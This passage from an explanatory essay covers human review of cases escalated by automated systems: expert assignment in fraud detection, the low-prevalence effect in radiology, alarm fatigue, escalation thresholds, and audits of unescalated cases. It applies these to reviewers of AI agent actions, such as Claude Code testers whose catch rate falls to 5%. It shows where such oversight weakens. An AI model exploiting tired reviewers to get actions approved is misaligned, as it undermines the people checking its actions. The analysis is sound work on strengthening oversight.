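Reviewers also differ in skill, and the best one can't take everything. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that ordinary learning to defer would send every case to the strongest fraud analyst, who should instead get the cases her colleagues are most likely to get wrong. For example, she might be right on 95% of easy alerts and 90% of hard ones, while a colleague is right on 90% and 60%. If there is one alert of each kind and each analyst can take only one, she should take the hard one. Together they then get an average of 1.8 alerts right, compared with 1.55 if they swap.

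Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built this into a system for a fraud team:

1. One model estimates the chance that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent.
2. A second model learns from past reviews how likely each analyst is to be right on a given application. It needs only one analyst's verdict per past case, which is often all a company has.
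3. For each batch of alerts, such as a day's, a solver looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of right decisions, within each analyst's limit. In training, both models give more weight to the costlier kind of error.

Managers can change the limits every day without retraining either model. The test used synthetic applications and nine simulated analysts, in six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs. In one scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. If a missed fraud counts as 1, errors in that scenario cost 4.58 per 100 alerts with the classifier alone, 4.0 with alerts shared out at random, 3.63 with an older method that sends each alert to the best analyst with time left, and 3.40 with the new system. The new system clearly beat the older method in five scenarios, and in the sixth it did no better than random sharing.

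Alves, Sampaio and Leitão (2023), in *FiFAR*, found no public fraud dataset suited to learning to defer and built one with 50 simulated analysts who, unlike real reviewers, don't tire. In the test, the classifier and each analyst had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so the results show who should get which alert but not how many should go to people.

The 2024 paper also argues against Mozannar and Sontag's remedy of training the classifier and the handover rule together. A classifier trained that way is weakest on the cases meant for people, so it will do badly if staff are absent and it has to decide those cases itself. The newer method from Kiyani and colleagues limits missed escalations rather than the number of requests, so somebody has to be available whenever requests rise.

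### Reviewers who stop finding what is rarely there

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the daily work of 14 American radiologists. They spread the images over nine months, so cancers stayed at about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in one session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the single session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work.

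The session differed from the clinic in more than the share of cancers. The readers knew it was an experiment and that no patient depended on them, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them less careful. Laboratory experiments that change only how rare the target is also find the effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first of these, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

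*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold, in the sense used earlier for models, moved much further towards answering "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the average shift is probably somewhat overstated.

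The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. So a supervisor who learns within seconds that each escalated case was harmless may become more inclined to approve the next one.

Frequent false alarms can also make people respond more slowly or not at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to designers who set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Security analysts face an extreme version, since software that watches networks for intruders often has a false alarm rate above 95%, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020). But the evidence on how people react is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable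 or not, and the paper cites simulator studies in which compliance changed little as false alarms varied.

A less attentive reviewer raises the threshold at which a review is worth its cost. Let *s* be the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer stops, and assume that she never stops a harmless one. If a case has a chance *p* of being dangerous, her chance of error on it is *h* = *p*(1 − *s*). Putting this into the cost rule, *p* − *h* > *c*/*L*, gives

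*p* > *c*/(*sL*)

The table sets the cost of a review at a twentieth of the cost of an error. It uses the radiologists' rates and those of the testers Anthropic hired to use Claude Code.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous cases stopped | Escalate when the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 5% |
| Radiologists, cancer in half of images | 88% | 5.7% |
| Radiologists, cancer in 1% of images | 70% | 7.1% |
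| Claude Code testers, early in a session | 17% | 29% |
| Claude Code testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 100% |

The radiologists' decline barely changes the threshold. With the testers' decline, asking a reviewer would be only just worthwhile even if a command were certain to be dangerous. Changing the job so that reviewers catch more would be better than raising the threshold to 100%, even though the calculation supports raising it.

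One way to do that may be to send them fewer harmless cases. If reviewers stopped 88% of the dangerous actions in the short queue from the two-stage check, they would stop 73 of the original 100. If they stopped only 70% in the long queue from the first filter, they would stop 65. The first filter is more sensitive, but using it alone would then stop fewer dangerous actions and require more than seven times as many reviews. The 88% and 70% rates come from mammography. One flag in ten was dangerous in the long queue, compared with one in 100 there, so attention may drop less. But the long queue does worse if reviewers stop fewer than 78% of the dangerous actions in it.

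### What to tell the reviewer

In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which favoured withholding the AI's verdict, the 198 participants were right on 58.4% of the images that the AI had handed over without a message. Telling them that the AI had deferred, without giving its answer, raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder.

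Showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average. When people saw the answer without the note, their accuracy rose 5.1 points on images the AI had right and fell 8.7 points on images it had wrong, to 41.9%, which is below chance. The AI was wrong on half of the images shown, slightly more often than on all the images it handed over. The researchers don't expect the result to hold for every task. Participants saw the note on only half of the images. In a real queue, every case would carry it, and it might soon lose its effect.

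Individual volunteers who had labelled the whole collection were right on 96.1% of images, compared with about 60% for participants on the images that the AI handed over. The two groups were different people, but much of the gap must come from the difficulty of the images. An organisation that estimates *h* from ordinary cases will therefore greatly overestimate how accurate its reviewers will be on escalated ones.

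### Comparing the remedies

Using two thresholds limits the number of reviews and works well when most errors have middling scores, but reviewers don't see the model's confident errors. A second check before a case reaches the reviewer removes false flags. It suits rare dangers and tired reviewers, although it also discards some real dangers, ten of the 93 in the example above. The second check can be a person, like Kaiser's remote nurses, but that only moves the tedious work to someone else.

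Multiplying the chance of an error by its severity works better than treating each as a separate reason to escalate. An 8% chance of an error that does 20 units of harm is an expected loss of 1.6, while a 2% chance of one that does 2,000 units is an expected loss of 40, so the second case should reach a reviewer first even though the model is more certain about it. A rule that escalates whatever is uncertain or severe would put both in the queue. The product is misleading when the model is confidently wrong, so a few kinds of action need a rule that ignores the model's estimate. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode's check never to approve sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do this has to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

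The ward evidence supports letting people at the scene escalate a case that the software has passed. In Gonem and colleagues' data, this added very little work, because staff called for a review after only 0.4% of observations that scored below five. Nottingham's nurses can also choose not to escalate a high score. That saves doctors many visits, but it brings back the reliance on one person's judgement that the score was meant to reduce.

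Managers can also make dangerous cases seem less rare by planting known ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T to 250 real ones helped people find more of the real targets, with almost no false alarms, but the planted displays took up a sixth of the work. When people looked for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Planted cases therefore have to resemble the real danger. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

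Having two people check every case instead would double the demand for reviewers, and Becker and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether it reduces the effect of rarity.

### Auditing cases that nobody escalated

None of these remedies shows how many errors got through. In the Nottingham data, 437 of 765 admissions had no urgent out-of-hours review, and 7.3% of those patients died in hospital. Some of those who died had probably reached the limit of what treatment could offer, and a review might have saved others, but the data don't distinguish the two groups. To count missed escalations, an organisation has to give reviewers a random sample of the cases that were not escalated.

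Such audits need large samples when errors are rare. In the 10,000-action example, the two-stage check leaves 17 dangerous actions among the roughly 9,877 it didn't flag. Auditors would have to check around 580 of these, on average, to find one dangerous action. If they checked 300 and found none, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous actions was below 1%, which would still allow nearly 100 of them.

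Uneven sampling makes better use of their time. Auditors might check one in ten cases just below the threshold and one in 200 of the rest, then count each error in the first group as ten and each error in the second as 200. Kiyani and colleagues weight their random checks by the same principle, which keeps the estimate right on average. But a single confident error far below the threshold adds 200 to the count, so estimates from small audits vary widely.

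Blocked cases need auditing too. A company can't find out whether a purchase it declined was honest, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* explains for fraud detection. Letting a small random share of suspicious purchases through would show how many were honest, but some fraud would get through as well. To compare reviewers fairly, Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some alerts at random, because an analyst who gets the hardest alerts will look worse than the others.

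Evans and colleagues propose auditing radiologists with planted mammograms, since the hospital already knows which images show cancer and doesn't have to wait years for the answer. A company can test its automatic check the same way, by feeding it known dangerous actions. But planted cases cover only dangers somebody has thought of, while a random sample may also turn up others.
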